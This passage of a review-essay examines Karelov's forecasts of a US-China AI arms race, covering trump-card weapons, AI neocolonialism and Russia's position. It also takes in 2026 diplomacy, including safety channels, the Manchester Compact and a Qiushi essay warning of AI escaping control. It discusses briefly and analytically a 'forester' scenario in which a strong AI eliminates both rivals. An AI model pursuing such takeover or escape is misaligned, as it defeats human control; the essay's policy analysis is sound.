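Karelov thinks the race will probably end in war, and he comes closest to explaining how in his account of Chinese weapons. The *shashoujian* (杀手锏), or "trump card" weapon, takes its name from a Chinese legend in which, as Karelov tells it, a fighter uses the weapon to surprise a stronger enemy with a trick, much as David felled Goliath with a sling. Karelov quotes Jiang Zemin, who led the Communist Party from 1989 to 2002, as saying that China should attack whatever the enemy fears most. Since then, Karelov writes, Chinese doctrine has prioritized such weapons.

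The obvious target in the American armed forces is the system that connects commanders to their troops. Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, calls the Chinese approach "systems destruction warfare". It aims mainly to paralyse the enemy's command and control electronically, and much less to destroy tanks, ships and aircraft.

Karelov's simplest example is a swarm of microdrones that puts an aircraft carrier out of action. The drones would act together, so losing a few would not matter much. They would only need to damage the ship's radar or flight deck, not sink it. But Karelov does not explain how such small drones would reach a carrier far out at sea or get through its defences, and he describes no test.

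He also describes missiles that perceive their surroundings, make decisions and learn. He quotes a senior Pentagon official, who said that the first nation to use an electromagnetic pulse weapon that can switch off enemy control systems would change the face of war. Karelov adds that this means combining such weapons with AI, but the quotation does not mention AI.

Weapons like these could make war more likely even if neither side wants it. A commander who expects to lose contact with his forces in the first minutes has a reason to shoot first. He may also have to guess whether a sudden failure of communications is a fault or an attack. Karelov does not make this argument, and without it his forecast of war has very little support.

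### AI neocolonialism

Karelov predicts AI neocolonialism, in which countries outside the race supply data to the countries with leading AI and depend on them. He writes that big data takes the place of gold and silver, and that the colonies can only hope for the colonisers' civilising spirit and financial help.

He thinks countries that seem far ahead of the third world in AI, such as France, Germany, India and South Korea, will become colonies too. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage, where he counts India, France and Britain among five countries that consider themselves AI pioneers, "not without reason". He also has little evidence that Europeans have accepted defeat, relying on an article from a corporate training company's website in which European specialists describe their strengths in AI as small drops of brilliance.

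His four hard cases differ. South Korea makes a large share of the world's memory chips, which AI data centres need in huge quantities, so the leaders depend on it too. German companies supply optics and lasers for the machines that print the most advanced chips. France has Mistral, which trains its own large models, though they trail the best American and Chinese ones. India comes closest to Karelov's description, because it has hundreds of millions of internet users, many of them on American platforms, and no leading model of its own.

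Open-weight models weaken the colonial comparison further. A company in Berlin or Delhi can download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers without sending data to China. But a country can be dependent without supplying data. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 because of American export controls, its foreign customers lost access to them, and their own governments had no say in the decision.

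By August 2026 the United States had also begun warning dozens of countries to choose between an American-led AI coalition and Beijing's programme, according to a summary of a Reuters report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026). This looks more like the blocs of the Cold War than like colonialism. A country courted by both sides can bargain, but how well depends on what it has to offer, and South Korea has more to offer than most.

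### Russia as a "special outsider"

Karelov makes an exception for one outsider, his own country, Russia. His first reason is a scenario in which outsiders overtake the leaders in military AI, taken from "The Algorithms of August", a 2018 *Foreign Policy* article by the political scientist Michael Horowitz. According to Karelov, Horowitz singles out Russia as potentially able, like China, to compete for leadership. Karelov does not explain the scenario, because he wanted to discuss only the most likely ones.

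His other reason is that Russia traditionally answers geopolitical challenges asymmetrically and still has a considerable scientific inheritance from the Soviet Union. He thinks this could have serious results if AI is combined with hypersonic weapons, electronic jamming or quantum computing. Like China with its interest in trump cards, Russia would be a weaker country looking for a weapon that cancels a stronger one's advantages. Karelov admits that the question needs a separate expert study.

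Russia has since lost part of that inheritance. Kiselev writes that Russia has fallen further behind technologically because of its war in Ukraine, the sanctions that followed and the departure of many specialists. Research spending as a share of GDP has barely changed since 2010. Russian AI projects such as GigaChat are niche products for the domestic market, particularly the state sector, and the most successful Russian technology businesses now operate abroad. One of them, Nebius, a Dutch company set up by the founder of Yandex, has a multibillion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with computing power.

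Kiselev also recalls that Loren Graham, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said at a St Petersburg forum in 2016 that Russia had long developed new technologies but always failed to commercialise them. Graham told his hosts, "You want the milk without the cow."

This does not settle the military question, because Kiselev writes about companies and Karelov about weapons. A state can buy weapons without a healthy consumer market, and Russia has gained years of experience with drones in Ukraine. But the best AI now comes from companies with enormous numbers of chips. A country that struggles to buy those chips and keep its engineers will find it hard to build comparable AI for its army.

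Kazakov (2026), writing on the Russian state news site Vesti, reports that the Russian historian Andrei Sidorov said in September that China and the United States hold their own dialogue on AI because they lead in it. Sidorov added that they unfortunately invite nobody else. He wanted Russia's political parties to make AI a priority.

### War or the forester

Karelov thinks the race could end in two ways. One is a great war, after which people will fight the next war with sticks and stones. In the other, which he calls the "AI singularity", the arms race speeds up AI until it produces a "strong" AI, which removes both rivals because it has no use for them. He compares this AI to the forester in a Russian joke. In a common version, Soviet partisans and German soldiers keep driving each other out of a forest until the forester throws everybody out. Karelov considers war much more likely but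 does not rule out the AI singularity.

He does not explain why a strong AI would behave this way. In his chapter of the working paper, Sheftelovich describes strong AI as ideally able to do at least what an adult human can. A program could meet that description and still do what its owners want. The forester would also need a goal that conflicts with theirs and enough power to defeat two armed states. A race makes both more likely, because a government in a hurry has less time to test a system and more reason to give it control of weapons.

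The joke is misleading in one respect. The forester was already in the forest before the fight began, whereas the rivals would have to build the AI themselves and could decide not to.

Karelov's two endings are also too few. He mentions that the end of the Cold War left the United States with almost unrivalled military power, but he does not consider that this race could also end with one side dropping out, or lead to a long standoff or a negotiated limit. His ranking was reasonable in 2018, when strong AI seemed remote and both countries already had the weapons for a great war, but it is harder to defend now that AI is far more capable.

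### A race that sustains itself

Karelov expects the inertia of AI nationalism and AI nationalisation to outlast any disappointment with AI itself, and thinks that overcoming it would take a lot of time and effort. He compares this inertia to that of other arms races but does not otherwise explain it. Secrecy is one likely source, because a government that cannot see a rival's programme cannot be sure that it has failed, and so keeps spending on its own. By the time disappointment sets in, the government also has laboratories and contractors whose income depends on the race.

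The same working paper contains some evidence against him. Sheftelovich describes the "AI winter" of the mid-1980s, when inflated expectations led to disappointment and scientists lost much of their interest in AI. The Cold War rivalry between the superpowers did not prevent this. But AI was then a minor part of the arms race, so the comparison is loose. Karelov's prediction remains untested because AI progress since 2018 has not been disappointing.

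If he is right, evidence that AI is overrated will not be enough to end the race. Evidence that it is dangerous may not be enough either, as long as each government fears its rival more than it fears AI. An agreement could still help if each government would prefer that both slow down but is most afraid of slowing down alone. Each would then keep racing while it cannot check what the other is doing, and would have a reason to stop once it can. Being able to check would not give a government that wants supremacy for its own sake a reason to stop.

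Karelov describes both motives, so his account does not show that agreement is impossible. He writes only that overcoming the inertia would be slow and difficult. Since he expects the inertia to grow, his argument supports negotiating early, although he does not draw that conclusion.

### Proposals for restraint

Karelov diagnoses the problem in his chapter but proposes no remedy. He reports that the open letter to the United Nations on lethal autonomous weapons warned of a "third revolution in warfare" comparable to gunpowder and nuclear weapons. He then cites NATO adviser Sandro Gaycken, who called such initiatives extremely complacent and said they could give authoritarian states an advantage. Gaycken's objection is fair against a pledge that only Western engineers sign, but it is less convincing against the letter, because a United Nations ban could also cover authoritarian states. The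 difficulty would be getting those states to accept the ban and checking that they complied.

Kolonin's chapter, just before Karelov's, is more constructive. He calls for an internationally monitored ban on these weapons and for rules between states that would open AI algorithms to independent audit. He also wants governments to fund research on controlling the goals of AI systems rather than their actions, which addresses the forester problem more directly than anything Karelov suggests.

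Later proposals go further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes only that the two countries find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research, which might create room to keep AI under human control despite their competition. A halt would depend on verification. Training a leading model takes many chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors could measure more easily than a rival's intentions.

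So far the two governments have agreed on much less. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that after a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI incidents and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. The work on military communications is directly relevant to Karelov's fear of war. CBS News describes no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that analysts also saw AI as a shared risk for the two countries, with competition looming.

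The two sides also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, but gave it different names. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council on an "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the next meeting was due by November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, wanted each government to be able to warn the other quickly of any serious incident involving its own country's models. But public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

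Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026) reports that Xi proposed AI cooperation again before he met Trump in Shenzhen in November, while disputes over American chip curbs continued. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to address security risks together and keep the technology under human control. The Russian technology site CNews (2026) argues that speeches at the United Nations in September had already shown how hard a common approach would be.

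These positions do not fit Karelov's picture of a China that presses on whatever the consequences. Xi's appeal may be partly tactical, since China is some months behind and would gain if the United States slowed down. But Chinese concern about losing control of AI is probably more than a tactic. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay for domestic readers. It warns that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay treats something like Karelov's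 forester as a serious danger, but it does not oblige any Chinese company to change what it builds.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, sets out Andy Burnham's plan to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Russia and the four countries that Karelov expected to become colonies all belong to the G20, so they would have a say that the US–China dialogue does not give them. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot make binding law, and Trump has already rejected global rules. Britain has not bound itself either, and Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill.
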